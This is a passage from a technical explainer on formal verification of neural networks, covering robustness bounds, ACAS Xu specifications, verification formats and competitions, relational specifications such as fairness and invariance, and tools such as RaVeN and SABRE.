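With ε = 0.1, x₁ can be anything from 0.6 to 0.8, and x₂ anything from 0.4 to 0.6. Then h₁ is between 1.0 and 1.4 and h₂ is between 0 and 0.4, so s is at least 1.0 − 0.4 = 0.6. The answer is therefore "yes" for all of these infinitely many inputs, and the network is locally robust at (0.7, 0.5) with this radius.

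With ε = 0.3, x₁ ranges from 0.4 to 1.0 and x₂ from 0.2 to 0.8. h₁ is at least 0.6 and h₂ is at most 0.8, so the lower bound on s is −0.2 and the proof fails. But the network is robust, because s never falls below 0.4. The interval bound is too low because it combines the minimum of h₁, which occurs only at x₁ = 0.4, with the maximum of h₂, which occurs only at x₁ = 1.0.

One remedy is to split the range of x₁ at 0.7 and treat each half separately. In the lower half, h₁ is at least 0.6 and h₂ at most 0.5. In the upper half, h₁ is at least 0.9 and h₂ at most 0.8. In both halves s is therefore at least 0.1, which completes the proof. With ε = 0.5, however, no amount of splitting would help, because the range then includes a counterexample, the input (0.7, 0), where s is 0 and the answer is "no".

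Each round of splitting can double the number of cases, which soon becomes unmanageable for an image. Leading tools therefore also use tighter bounds. α,β-CROWN, for instance, tracks linear expressions in the inputs instead of plain intervals. In the example with ε = 0.1, neither sum inside the brackets can be negative, so s equals (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₂. Keeping this expression gives the exact range of s, from 0.8 to 1.2. Tools still often run out of time on larger networks without finding a proof or a counterexample.

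### ACAS Xu: inputs with a physical meaning

Engineers can write more informative rules when a network's inputs are physical quantities. The standard example is ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its networks take five measurements, including the distance to another aircraft (the intruder), angles and speeds. They use these to score five advisories: a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or "clear of conflict". The system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

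The engineers who designed the software formulated properties that the networks should have. One of them, as Cordeiro and colleagues describe it, is that the network must not advise "clear of conflict" if the intruder is directly ahead and moving towards the aircraft. Another, which Alberti and colleagues use as an example, reads:

distance ≥ 55,947.691 and own speed ≥ 1,145 and intruder speed ≤ 60 implies score of "clear of conflict" ≤ 1,500

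The distance is in feet and the speeds are in feet per second, so the rule covers slow intruders at least 17 kilometres away. For these intruders, the score of "clear of conflict" must not be too high.

An aviation engineer can judge whether these rules are sensible, and each covers infinitely many situations. They are still only partial specifications. For example, the rule about an intruder directly ahead excludes one advisory but does not determine which of the other four is right.

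The formula a verification tool receives also differs from the one the engineers wrote, because the networks work with rescaled numbers. For example, the limit of 1,500 becomes (1,500 − 7.519) / 373.950 = 3.991. If the rescaling is wrong, the tool may prove something other than what the engineers meant. Cordeiro and colleagues call this kind of mismatch the embedding gap.

Alberti and colleagues addressed it by letting users write properties in physical units and adding the rescaling to the network itself. This made verification harder. The tool PyRAT had proved one ACAS Xu property in 25 seconds, but it timed out on the version in physical units. The Python version of Marabou, maraboupy, reported counterexamples to three properties that should not have any. Alberti and colleagues traced an inconsistency between the two versions of Marabou and reported it to the developers.

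### VNN-LIB, CAISAR and Vehicle

Most tools read the property from a file in a common format called VNN-LIB, and the network from a separate file. The VNN-LIB file describes a counterexample, using limits on the inputs and a condition that defines a wrong output. The tool proves the property by showing that no input fits this description. For local robustness, the file contains a lower and an upper limit for every input number, and the condition that some other label scores at least as high as the original one. In an example from Cordeiro and colleagues with 792 inputs and ten labels, the one-line definition grows to a couple of thousand lines.

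Version 1.0 of VNN-LIB could refer only to a single run of a single network. Users could not use it to compare two networks or two runs of the same network, or to apply a property to every image in a data set. Its grammar and meaning were not precisely defined, so different tools accepted slightly different versions of it.

People worked around these limits by moving parts of the specification into the network. In one benchmark, a network predicts settings for a power grid. The benchmark's developers added layers that calculate how far the predictions violate the grid's constraints, because VNN-LIB has no sine or cosine. To compare several networks, users merged them into one. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) object in *VNN-LIB 2.0* that the tool then verifies something other than the networks in use, and that it cannot share bounds between copies of the same network.

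CAISAR and Vehicle are languages for writing more general specifications, which software translates for the verification tools. Both languages let users apply a property to every example in a data set. CAISAR can also express properties of several networks, and passes its queries to nine tools. Vehicle checks in advance that the sizes of inputs and outputs match, and it can connect a result about a network to a proof about the larger system. But it works with far fewer tools than CAISAR, according to Cordeiro and colleagues.

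A property that users can write in these languages may still be too hard to prove. Alberti and colleagues used CAISAR to specify how two networks in sequence should behave when the input to the first changes slightly. maraboupy rejected the property, probably because it found a counterexample, and two other tools gave no answer within an hour. Another property required that the outputs of two networks never differ by more than 0.125, and every tool timed out.

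VNN-LIB 2.0, which Roy and colleagues presented in 2026, adds several of these features to the common format. A file can now refer to several networks and to values inside them. It can also state that two networks have the same structure but different weights, or that they are identical, which lets a property compare two runs of the same network. The format has a precise grammar and meaning, which its designers checked for consistency in the proof assistant Agda.

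VNN-LIB 2.0 also makes users choose a number type. Many tools treat networks as functions on exact real numbers, but computers round at every step, so a proof may not hold for the network in use. Users who accept this risk must now say so. VNN-LIB 2.0 still cannot refer to a data set, so a user who wants to check 1,000 images needs CAISAR, Vehicle or a script to generate the queries.

### The 2026 competition

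Researchers have compared verification tools in a yearly competition since 2020. In July 2026, eleven teams entered thirteen tools, up from eight teams the year before (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). α,β-CROWN won, ahead of Vibecheck, PyRAT, NeuralSAT and NNV. Developers at Stony Brook University built Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming assistant. The final score compares each tool with the best one on each benchmark, so it does not show what share of the problems the tools solved.

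There were 3,618 problems, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. Ladner and colleagues list the benchmarks, some of which appear in this table.

| Benchmark | Numbers in the input | What the tools try to prove | Problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 5 | Rules about collision advisories | 186 |
| Power grid (ml4acopf) | 22–402 | Predicted settings violate the grid's constraints by no more than a tolerance | 69 |
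| Generated road images (cGAN) | 5 | The distance estimated from a generated image of a vehicle matches the requested distance | 21 |
| Small vision transformers (ViT) | 3,072 | The label stays the same under small changes | 200 |
| Traffic signs | about 2,700–12,000 | The label stays the same under small changes | 45 |
| VGGNet16 | 150,528 | The label stays the same under changes to one, several or all input values | 18 |

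The properties in the first three rows concern the task itself, because the inputs have a known meaning. For the generated road images, the network includes an image generator whose inputs are a distance and four numbers that vary the surroundings, so the property covers only images that this generator can produce. For the networks that classify photographs, the tools check only local robustness.

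A correct proof or counterexample earned 10 points, a wrong answer lost 150, and no answer scored zero, so guessing would raise a tool's expected score only if it was right more than 15 times out of 16. But the organisers generally do not know the right answers in advance. If two tools disagree, the one claiming a counterexample has to produce it, and the organisers check it by running the network on it. A false proof can therefore go unnoticed if no tool finds a counterexample.

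A sound verifier never reports that a false property holds, but the competition also accepts unsound tools. SobolBox, which came twelfth, reports that a property holds if its search through selected inputs suggests that no violation exists. Its developer describes these results as "high-confidence but unsound".

### Robustness at 1,000 images

Suppose a sound verifier proves *Pedestrian* locally robust at 1,000 test images, with a radius of 1/255. Then neither sensor noise nor deliberate tampering can change the answer on these images as long as no brightness value moves by more than one step. Testing could not establish this, because there are too many altered images to try.

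But the proof does not show that the network recognises pedestrians. A function that answers "no" to every image is locally robust everywhere. If the network misses the pedestrian in one of the test images, the proof guarantees that it also misses the pedestrian in every image nearby. A developer who has correct labels for the 1,000 images can see which answers are right. If 930 are, the proof extends both the 930 correct answers and the 70 wrong ones to nearby images. The two vision transformers in the competition are right on only about 60% and 62% of ordinary test images, but a tool can still prove them robust at an image they get wrong.

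The regions around the test images are also very small. If a pedestrian in a dark coat takes a step in front of a bright wall, the brightness of some pixels may fall from 200 to 40, and then even the next frame from the same camera lies outside the region that the proof covers.

If the 1,000 images are a random sample from the conditions of use, the share that the network classifies both correctly and robustly estimates the same share among new images. This estimate relies on statistical inference as well as the proof. The competition's results on vision transformers do not support such an estimate, because the benchmark's developers removed images for which they could easily find a counterexample and images for which a simple method could already prove robustness.

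A larger radius would cover more images, but at some point it would require wrong answers. At dusk, a pedestrian's clothes may differ from the road behind them by only 25 brightness steps. With a radius of 30/255, the permitted changes could erase the pedestrian, and local robustness would then require the network to answer "yes" for an empty road.

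## What can be specified by comparing outputs on related inputs?

A developer can specify how a pedestrian detector's answers on two related images should compare, even though nobody can define "shows a pedestrian" in terms of pixels. If a program draws light snow over a photograph of a street, the picture still shows the same people, so the detector should give the same answer for both versions. If it answers "yes" for one and "no" for the other, we know without looking at the photograph that at least one answer is wrong.

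A relational specification is a requirement on two or more runs of a component taken together. To specify how a pedestrian detector should respond when an image is changed, the developer has to define the change, which is easier than defining a pedestrian. For snow, a program that adds it to a given picture is enough, and the program doesn't have to recognise snow in all its forms.

### Hyperproperties and k-safety

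The theory behind such requirements comes from computer security. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) describes each execution of a system as a trace, the sequence of states the system passes through. A trace property is a set of traces, and a system satisfies it if all of its traces belong to the set. One example is the rule that a program must not send anything over the network after it has read a file. A single trace that breaks this rule proves that the program violates the property.

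Some security policies can only be checked by comparing traces, the records of single runs. Noninterference, for example, requires that commands from users with access to secrets not affect what other users see, so we have to compare a trace with what happens when those commands are removed. A trace property is a set of acceptable traces and cannot express this requirement. Clarkson and Schneider therefore define a hyperproperty as a set of sets of traces, where each inner set contains all the traces of one acceptable system.

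For an image classifier, a run is an input x with its output f(x). The ACAS Xu rules about collision advisories are trace properties, since a tool can check them one run at a time. Seshia and colleagues also count local robustness as a trace property. Its reference image is fixed in advance, so one altered image with a different label is a complete counterexample. The snow rule has no fixed reference image, so a counterexample consists of two runs.

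A relational specification is a k-safety property if k runs are enough to prove a violation. The snow rule is a 2-safety property, and an ordinary rule about single runs is a 1-safety property. A limit on the mean response time over all runs is a hyperproperty but not a k-safety property for any k, because enough other fast runs could bring the mean below the limit however slow the k runs are.

Clarkson and Schneider show that restricting a system to fewer behaviours can break some hyperproperties, but never safety hyperproperties. For example, if a detector satisfies the snow rule on all street photographs, it also satisfies it on those taken at night, but its accuracy may be lower on night images than overall.

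### Invariance and equivariance

The snow rule is an example of invariance. For a transformation T, it reads:

for all x, f(T(x)) = f(x)

Seshia and colleagues express the same idea by dividing the inputs into classes and requiring the same output for every input in a class. In their example, a network that detects cars should give the same answer wherever the car is in the image and however large it appears.

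Whether a transformation is harmless depends on the task. Mirroring a photograph does not add or remove pedestrians, but it turns a "left turn only" sign into a "right turn only" sign.

Sometimes the output should change in a predictable way. This is equivariance:

for all x, f(T(x)) = T′(f(x))

Here T′ is the change to the output that corresponds to the change T in the input. Suppose a detector draws a box from column 200 to column 260 of an image 1,000 columns wide. In the mirror image, the box must run from column 740 to column 800. Invariance is the special case in which T′ leaves the output unchanged.

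### Monotonicity and individual fairness

Networks that assess loan applications work with quantities such as income, for which more is better. If an applicant with an income of $40,000 gets a loan, an otherwise identical applicant with $45,000 should get one too. This is monotonicity:

for all x₁, x₂, x₁ ≼ x₂ implies f(x₁) ≤ f(x₂)

The symbol ≼ means that the second applicant has at least as high an income and is the same in every other respect. *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* (Boetius and Leue, 2023) gives a formula for monotonicity that omits the second requirement, so it restricts one input and leaves the others free. Applied to loans, this formula would force two applicants with equal incomes to receive equal scores whatever their debts, because each has an income at least as high as the other's, and the network could then use only income to set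 scores.

Individual fairness requires similar treatment for similar people. Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, split each input into sensitive attributes a, such as gender, and the remaining attributes r. In this notation, the usual definition reads:

for all (a, r), (a′, r′), a ≠ a′ and ‖r − r′‖ ≤ ε implies f(a, r) = f(a′, r′)

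With ε = 0, the specification covers pairs of applicants who differ only in gender. Boetius and Leue call this case dependency fairness and consider it too simple a criterion, because a developer can satisfy it by withholding the sensitive attribute from the network. A network that is not given an applicant's ethnicity may still infer it from the postcode.

Counterfactual fairness, which Seshia and colleagues also describe, compares the applicant with the person they would have been if the sensitive attribute were different. That person might live elsewhere or earn less, so the comparison needs a causal model of how the attributes affect each other. Group fairness is a probabilistic specification because it compares approval rates across populations.

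### Global and semantic robustness

Local robustness protects the neighbourhood of one given image. Global robustness extends the requirement to every pair of close inputs in a region X:

for all x, x′ in X, ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε implies f(x) ≈ f(x′)

The symbol ≈ can mean that the labels are equal, or that no output score changes by more than a tolerance δ. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) uses a version with both tolerances, ε and δ, on a rectangular input region. Lipschitz continuity is a related property that limits the change in the output to K times the change in the input, for some fixed K.

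In the small network from the discussion of interval bounds, with s = max(0, x₁ + x₂) − max(0, x₁ − x₂), changing each input by at most ε changes s by at most 2ε from any starting point, so K is 2. At the input (0.7, 0.5), s is 1.0, so with ε = 0.3 it cannot fall below 0.4, which is the exact bound that plain intervals missed. Because K is a global property, the same value gives a guarantee at every other input without a new proof.

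Distance between pixels is a poor measure of how much a scene has changed, since a single step by a pedestrian in a dark coat can alter many brightness values by a large amount. Seshia (2021), in the slides *Formal Specification for Machine Learning Systems*, asks how to treat such large pixel changes that leave the input equivalent. Semantic robustness measures closeness in a description of the scene, which a renderer R then turns into pixels:

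for all scenes s, s′, s ≈ s′ implies f(R(s)) ≈ f(R(s′))

The scene description might list each person's position and clothing, and the height of the sun. Two scenes are close if these entries differ only slightly or in ways that do not matter.

Semantic robustness is more useful when the scene description does not determine the correct output. A list of objects does not determine the correct steering angle, for example, but moving a parked car by two centimetres should hardly change that angle. A pedestrian detector in a simulator hardly needs this rule, because a developer can check each answer against the scene description.

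Some renderers are differentiable, meaning a program can calculate how a small change to the scene affects each pixel. Methods that search for harmful pixel changes can then search for harmful scene changes instead. Seshia presents an example with SqueezeDet, an object-detection network, on computer-generated street scenes.

### A common form for global properties

Boetius and Leue's formalism covers monotonicity, Lipschitz continuity, dependency fairness and two versions of global robustness. The user expresses a property through two small auxiliary networks, built by hand rather than trained. For global robustness, the first takes an input and a shift of at most ε in each input value, and returns both the original and the shifted input. The second takes the tested network's outputs for both and subtracts the largest difference between them from δ, the allowed difference. The result is negative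 exactly when the pair violates the property.

In Boetius and Leue's other version of global robustness, the classifier has an extra label for "not robust here". Two close inputs are acceptable if they get the same label or if at least one gets the extra label. Boetius and Leue left experiments to future work, but their construction turns a relational specification into an ordinary one that existing verification tools can read.

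### Tests in five domains

In *Specifying and Testing k-Safety Properties for Machine-Learning Models*, Christakis, Eniser and colleagues (2022) wrote and tested relational specifications for a wide range of tasks. In their language, Nomos, a user writes a precondition on the inputs, a short piece of code that runs the model one or more times, and a postcondition on the outputs. Software turns this specification into a test program.

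One data set comes from COMPAS, a commercial tool that American judges and parole officers use to estimate how likely a defendant is to commit further crimes. A rule for models trained on these data is that more felonies must not lower the predicted risk. The test program picks a person's record from the data and adds between one and ten felonies, discarding the case if the total exceeds 20. It then runs the model on the original and changed records and reports a violation if the predicted risk falls.

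This method is called metamorphic testing. The tester changes an input in a way that makes it known how the two outputs should be related, even if neither correct output is known. Christakis and colleagues illustrate it with a database search. If a user removes a condition from the search, the new search must return at least as many results as the old one. Because the method needs no labels, a developer could test the snow rule on a million unlabelled street photographs.

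The team ran 5,000 tests for each property and repeated the procedure ten times. Each row of the table gives the average number of distinct violations by neural networks for all the properties in that row combined.

| Task | Example of a property | Properties tested | Properties violated | Distinct violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of reoffending (COMPAS) | More felonies must not lower the risk | 12 | 7 | 960 |
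| Loan decisions (German Credit) | Asking for more money must not make approval more likely | 10 | 6 | 295 |
| Handwritten digits | If the blurred digit is classified correctly, so is the sharp one | 1 | 1 | 22 |
| Spoken commands | If the noisy recording is classified correctly, so is the clean one | 1 | 1 | 14 |
| Hotel reviews | More complaints must not make the review more positive | 4 | 4 | 3,288 |
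| Moon-landing game | Lowering the ground must not turn a safe landing into a crash | 2 | 2 | 3,459 |

The tests also covered decision trees on the first two tasks. Of the 30 properties, 24 were violated by at least one model. The violation rate ranged from fewer than one test in 200 for the digits to about one in three for the landing game. The landing game involves chance, so its property compares ten games from the original starting position with ten from the easier one, using the same random numbers. It is therefore a 20-safety property.

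Christakis and colleagues note that even a perfectly accurate model could violate a property. For instance, if people with long criminal records reoffend less often than those with short ones in some age group, an accurate model breaks the rule about felonies. The developer then has to decide whether to keep the rule as a policy or drop it as a false claim about the world. The rules for blurred digits and noisy recordings do not raise this problem, because any violation of them includes a wrong answer.

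In a small follow-up study, the team trained the landing program partly from starting positions where earlier tests had found violations. They compared ten such training runs with ten ordinary ones, taking the version with the fewest violations from each run. The new method produced fewer violations in eight of the ten comparisons and the same number in the other two.

### A classifier that always gives the same answer

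A function that outputs "no" for every image is locally and globally robust, monotone and individually fair, and it satisfies the snow rule and every other invariance. Equivariance is slightly harder to satisfy with a constant output, because a detector that always draws the same box fails the mirror test unless the box is in the centre, although a detector that never draws a box passes.

Less extreme versions of this occur in practice. Of the properties that Christakis and colleagues tested, six were not violated by any model. Four of these concerned attributes that almost never affected the model's output. One was an applicant's instalment rate, the share of disposable income that repayments take up. The models satisfied the property about this rate because it had almost no effect on their outputs.

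Relational specifications therefore need to be combined with a requirement that refers to the correct answers, such as a minimum accuracy on labelled images. A classifier that always answers "no" would fail any reasonable accuracy target on a balanced test set.

### How far a label reaches

An invariance and a label together determine more than either does alone. If a labeller has marked a photograph "yes" and mirroring must not change the answer, the mirror image must also get a "yes". With 1,000 labelled photographs, this rule determines the answers for up to 2,000 images. Additional transformations extend each label to more images, some of which may look very different from the original.

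But the specification leaves the answer open for every image that the transformations do not connect to a labelled one. Suppose no sequence of permitted transformations, applied forwards or backwards, links a photograph of a person on crutches to any labelled photograph. If a classifier respects all the labels and invariances, reversing its answer on this photograph and on all images linked to it produces another classifier that also respects them. The specification allows both classifiers, although at most one is right about the person on crutches.

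Mirroring an image, shifting it or adding snow to it cannot turn a standing person into one sitting in a wheelchair. A simulator can make that change, but only for the kinds of people and wheelchairs its developers have modelled.

### Why global robustness needs a confidence threshold

No useful classifier can satisfy global robustness with equal labels. We can turn a photograph of a pedestrian into one of an empty road by moving each brightness value towards its value in the second photograph in steps of 1/255. This takes at most 255 rounds, and each image differs from the one before by at most 1/255. If every pair of images that close must get the same label, the pedestrian and the empty road must get the same label too. The same argument applies to any two images, so the network must give every image the same label.

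When inputs can vary continuously, a smaller distance ε only makes the chain longer. In a connected region (one without gaps), a finite chain of steps shorter than ε links every pair of points. Boetius and Leue, and also Athavale and colleagues, point out that the simple definition forces a single output everywhere.

Restricting the rule to realistic images does not reliably solve the problem either. The restriction excludes the chain above, because its middle images show a transparent pedestrian, which no camera would record. But a real pedestrian can walk slowly behind a lorry, and a camera filming this produces a chain of realistic images that also leads from "yes" to "no".

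Athavale and colleagues repair the definition by letting the label change where the network is unsure. A classifier usually computes a probability for each label, and its confidence, conf(x), is the highest of these. For a threshold κ, they require:

for all x, x′, ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε and conf(x) > κ implies f(x) = f(x′)

Any chain of neighbouring inputs that runs from a "yes" to a "no" must include two neighbours with different labels. The rule now permits this only if the confidence is at most κ for both inputs, so an input labelled with higher confidence must still have the same label as all its neighbours.

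The small network with K = 2 satisfies this definition. Suppose s is its score for "yes" minus its score for "no". The usual formula gives the more likely label a probability, or confidence, of 1/(1 + e^(−|s|)). With ε = 0.1, s changes by at most 0.2, so the label can change only if |s| is at most 0.2, where the confidence is below 0.55. The network is therefore globally robust with a threshold of 0.55. With ε = 0.3, the same calculation gives a threshold of about 0.65.

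A high threshold can also make the requirement empty. Athavale and colleagues acknowledge that a network with low confidence everywhere satisfies it trivially, and their results suggest that this can happen in practice. For a small network trained on the German Credit data, they found counterexamples at thresholds below 0.7 but proved robustness at 0.75, and they report that the proof holds for all input distances. If these include a distance that spans the whole input range, every input counts as close to every other. The property can then hold only if the network gives every input the same label or never exceeds the threshold. The counterexamples show that it gives different labels to different inputs, so it would never be more than 75% confident, and the proof would guarantee nothing about its decisions.

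The opposite problem arises when the threshold is very low. Two of their networks, which predict incomes and law exam results, passed at a threshold of 0.5. With only two labels, the more likely one has a probability of at least one half, so this threshold excludes almost nothing. By the chain argument, gradual changes in the inputs can then hardly ever change the label. Anyone who relies on such a proof should also check how often the network exceeds the threshold and how often it gives each label.

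The fairness results for COMPAS are easier to interpret. When ethnicity was the only sensitive attribute, the team proved that the label did not depend on it at confidences above 0.999, but found a real counterexample at 0.969. The guarantee therefore covers only predictions made with very high confidence. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) reports that the definition can also be too strict, because networks that seem secure may fail it, and proposes a weaker, symmetric version.

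### When the snow hides the pedestrian

Some invariances hold only for small changes. Light snow does not affect whether a photograph shows a pedestrian, but enough snow turns a photograph of a pedestrian and a photograph of an empty road into the same white rectangle. If adding snow must never change the label, both photographs must get the same label as the rectangle, so no classifier can follow this rule and also label both photographs correctly.

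Limiting the amount of snow in T is not enough if the rule applies to all images, because T can then add more snow to an image that is already snowy. The developer also has to restrict the starting point:

for all clear photographs x and all amounts of snow q ≤ Q, f(snow(x, q)) = f(x)

A snowy image is not a clear photograph, so the chain ends after one step. The developer must define "clear", but can do so with a fixed collection of photographs or with simulated scenes whose description includes the weather.

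The rule for blurred digits avoids the problem in another way, because it works in only one direction. If the model recognises the blurred digit, it must also recognise the sharp one. When the blur is so heavy that the model gets the digit wrong, the rule requires nothing. However, checking the rule requires the correct label, and a model that fails on every blurred image satisfies it.

It is also hard to choose a single limit Q, because a few flakes can cover a pedestrian 80 metres away, while a pedestrian 10 metres away remains visible in a snowstorm. With a simulator, the developer could instead calculate how much of the pedestrian the flakes cover, and require the same answer as long as at least half of the body is visible. Whether one half is the right limit depends on what people can still recognise, which experimenters can measure.

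## How are relational specifications verified?

Most verification tools check properties of a single run of a network, but a violation of a relational specification consists of two or more runs. The standard solution is self-composition, which turns several runs of a network into one run of a larger network.

### Two copies side by side

To check a 2-safety property of a network f, the developer combines two copies of f into one network that takes the concatenated inputs x and x′ and returns the concatenated outputs f(x) and f(x′). For global robustness, an ordinary precondition can then require the two halves of the input to be close, and an ordinary postcondition can require the two halves of the output to be close. Any input that violates this specification contains a pair x, x′ on which f is not robust. Checking a k-safety property requires k copies.

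The two auxiliary networks that Boetius and Leue use to express a property fit into this scheme. One generates the inputs to the copies, and the other checks their outputs. Existing tools can verify the combined network if they accept networks whose paths branch and rejoin, as α,β-CROWN does.

The difficulty is the amount of computation required. The non-linear steps in these networks mostly apply the ReLU function, max(0, z), which is linear on either side of zero. An exact method can treat z ≥ 0 and z ≤ 0 as separate cases, but n neurons have up to 2ⁿ combinations of cases. That is about 10¹⁵ for 50 neurons and about 10³⁰ for two copies of the same network. Tools therefore calculate with bounds wherever they can, but the usual bounds work badly on two copies.

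### Tracking the difference

Take the function f(x) = max(0, 2x) for x between −1 and 1, and suppose that x and x′ are at most 0.1 apart. A tool that bounds each copy separately finds that f(x) and f(x′) both lie between 0 and 2, so their difference lies between −2 and 2. This calculation ignores how close the inputs are, so it would give the same result for inputs at opposite ends of the interval.

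RaVeN, a tool that Banerjee, Xu and Singh presented in 2024, also calculates a range for the difference between the copies at every neuron. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* describes the procedure. At the input, the difference lies between −0.1 and 0.1. The next step multiplies both inputs by 2, so the range becomes −0.2 to 0.2. If a layer adds a constant, it cancels because it is the same in both copies.

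ReLU never increases the difference between two values. If both are positive, the difference stays the same, and if both are negative, it becomes 0. If one is positive and the other negative, the new difference lies between 0 and the old one. The outputs of f therefore differ by at most 0.2. The inputs x = 1 and x′ = 0.9 reach this limit, with outputs 2 and 1.8.

### Linear bounds and false alarms

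Ranges alone are not enough to verify larger networks. The small network from the discussion of interval bounds computes s = max(0, a) − max(0, b), where a = x₁ + x₂ and b = x₁ − x₂. Suppose both inputs lie between −1 and 1, and each may change by at most 0.1. The specification requires that s not change by more than 0.25. This requirement holds because s can change by at most 0.2.

Here Δ is the difference between the copies, and h₁ and h₂ are max(0, a) and max(0, b). Bounding each copy separately only limits Δs to between −4 and 4. Tracking ranges of differences narrows this to between −0.4 and 0.4, because Δa and Δb lie between −0.2 and 0.2, and so do Δh₁ and Δh₂. This is still too wide to prove the requirement, because the ranges do not record that Δh₁ and Δh₂ depend on the same two input changes.

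RaVeN keeps the connection by bounding each ReLU difference with two straight lines. If Δa lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, then:

l(u − Δa)/(u − l) ≤ Δh₁ ≤ u(Δa − l)/(u − l)

With l = −0.2 and u = 0.2, this becomes:

0.5Δa − 0.1 ≤ Δh₁ ≤ 0.5Δa + 0.1

The same lines apply to Δh₂ and Δb. Subtracting the lower line for Δh₂ from the upper line for Δh₁ gives Δs ≤ 0.5(Δa − Δb) + 0.2. Since Δa − Δb equals 2Δx₂, Δs is at most 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3. This bound is closer to the true limit but still exceeds 0.25.

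The lines allow differences that cannot occur. For example, when Δa is 0, Δh₁ must also be 0, but the lines allow anything from −0.1 to 0.1. The calculation may therefore report a pair of inputs as a counterexample because their outputs seem to differ by 0.3. The tool finds that this is a false alarm when it runs the network on the pair and the outputs differ by at most 0.2.

This method is sound because the calculated range always contains every difference that can occur. It is also incomplete, meaning it may fail to prove a true property.

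RaVeN reduces false alarms by also using the range of each neuron in each copy. If a neuron's value before the ReLU is negative throughout the input region, the difference after the ReLU is 0, and if it is positive throughout, the ReLU does not change the difference. In the example, a and b can each be positive or negative, so the ranges don't help.

### Splitting a difference

Branch and bound removes many of the remaining false alarms by dividing the problem into cases. The tool first tries to prove the property with its bounds. If that fails, it runs the network on the supposed counterexample and stops if the violation is real. Otherwise, it picks a neuron, splits the problem into two cases and repeats these steps on each, until it has proved every case or runs out of time.

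Tools for single runs split on the sign of a neuron's value before the ReLU. SABRE, the tool that *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* introduces, splits on the sign of the difference between the copies instead. In the example, this is enough to prove the requirement. Swapping the two inputs reverses the sign of Δs, so an upper limit for all pairs also provides the lower one. There are three cases:

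- If Δa ≤ 0, then Δh₁ is at most 0. Since Δh₂ is at least −0.2, Δs is at most 0.2.
- If Δa ≥ 0 and Δb ≥ 0, then Δh₁ is at most Δa and Δh₂ is at least 0, so Δs is at most 0.2.
- If Δa ≥ 0 and Δb ≤ 0, then Δh₁ is at most Δa and Δh₂ is at least Δb. Δs is then at most Δa − Δb = 2Δx₂, which is at most 0.2.

Splitting on the sign of a in one copy would be less direct, because Δh₁ also depends on the sign of a in the other copy.

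The SABRE paper compares the two kinds of split on its own tiny network. The output difference lies between −0.15 and 0.15 after a split on a single neuron, but between −0.067 and 0.15 after a split on the difference at the same neuron. The second range is presumably for one of the two cases, and the other case has its mirror image, −0.15 to 0.067. If so, one split on the difference would not lower the overall limit of 0.15, but it would bring each case closer to a proof, as the first split does in the example above.

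Splitting only on differences leaves the method incomplete however long it runs. For example, a network that calculates max(0, x) twice and subtracts one result from the other always outputs 0. But if a tool has only the constraint that Δx is positive, it can bound each of the two ReLU differences only between 0 and Δx, so it cannot conclude that they cancel. Splitting on the sign of x in both copies would settle every case exactly. SABRE still splits only on differences because those splits usually tighten the bounds faster.

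### SABRE on 817 problems

SABRE's developers tested it on five networks, including ones for MNIST digits, small colour photographs (CIFAR) and German traffic signs (GTSRB). SABRE runs RaVeN first and splits only the problems that RaVeN cannot solve, so the last two columns count problems solved beyond those RaVeN solves. For single-neuron splitting, the table gives the more successful of two variants.

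| Network | Neurons | Problems | Solved by RaVeN | Added by splitting single neurons | Added by splitting differences (SABRE) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 305 | 230 | 42 | 9 | 67 |
| MNIST, fully connected | 1,034 | 156 | 31 | 27 | 54 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 9,518 | 156 | 23 | 8 | 27 |
| CIFAR, convolutional | 4,862 | 158 | 10 | 31 | 23 |
| GTSRB, convolutional | 6,287 | 117 | 9 | 23 | 33 |

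RaVeN solved 115 problems and SABRE solved another 204, together 39% of the total. The time limit ranged from seven minutes for ACAS Xu to two hours for the hardest image problems. The remaining 498 problems may include both false properties and true ones that were too hard to prove.

SABRE estimates how much each possible neuron split would tighten the final bound and picks the most promising one. A version that picked at random added 116 solutions instead of 204.

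Single-neuron splitting did better than SABRE on CIFAR, mainly when the two images could differ by only one brightness step. In that case, it added 16 solutions and SABRE added five. When the images could differ by three steps, SABRE added eight and single-neuron splitting added four. The developers' explanation is that splitting small differences gains little, and that the CIFAR network has many more neurons whose sign the bounds cannot determine.

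The properties in these tests have the form of global robustness, but only the ACAS Xu problems use the original benchmark's full operating range. For the image networks, both images in a pair must lie within a small box around one chosen image. In the largest box for MNIST and CIFAR, each brightness value can differ from the chosen image's by at most 12 steps on a scale of about 256. A proof for such a box therefore covers little more than a local robustness proof does.

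### Proofs with a confidence threshold

Athavale and colleagues used self-composition to check global robustness and fairness over a network's whole input range. Their properties require equal labels only when the network's confidence is above a threshold. They gave the verification tool Marabou two copies of the network and used it to search for two inputs that satisfy the closeness condition, where the first gets a confident label and the second gets a different label. If no such pair exists, the property holds. Marabou cannot compare labels directly, so they ran separate queries for each possible label.

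The confidence formula was a further obstacle, because it contains exponentials and Marabou can guarantee an answer only for functions made of straight pieces. Athavale and colleagues replaced the curve with 35 line segments. This is accurate for two labels, but with n labels they also need a cruder approximation, whose error can reach:

(n − 2) / (√(n − 1) + 1)²

The line segments also add a small error. For three labels, the formula gives an error of about 0.17, so to prove a property for all predictions with confidence above 0.9, Athavale and colleagues have to prove it for approximate confidence above about 0.73. For ten labels, the error is 0.5. The soundness proof also requires the approximate confidence to exceed 0.5, so the lowest threshold they could certify would be 1, which no prediction exceeds. The method therefore cannot give a useful guarantee for a classifier of the ten digits,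 and they limit it to networks with two to five outputs.

The approximation can also cause false alarms, because a counterexample's true confidence may be below the threshold. For this reason, the team could not decide whether the three-label COMPAS network is fair between ethnic groups at confidences between 0.969, where they found a counterexample, and 0.999, above which they proved it fair.

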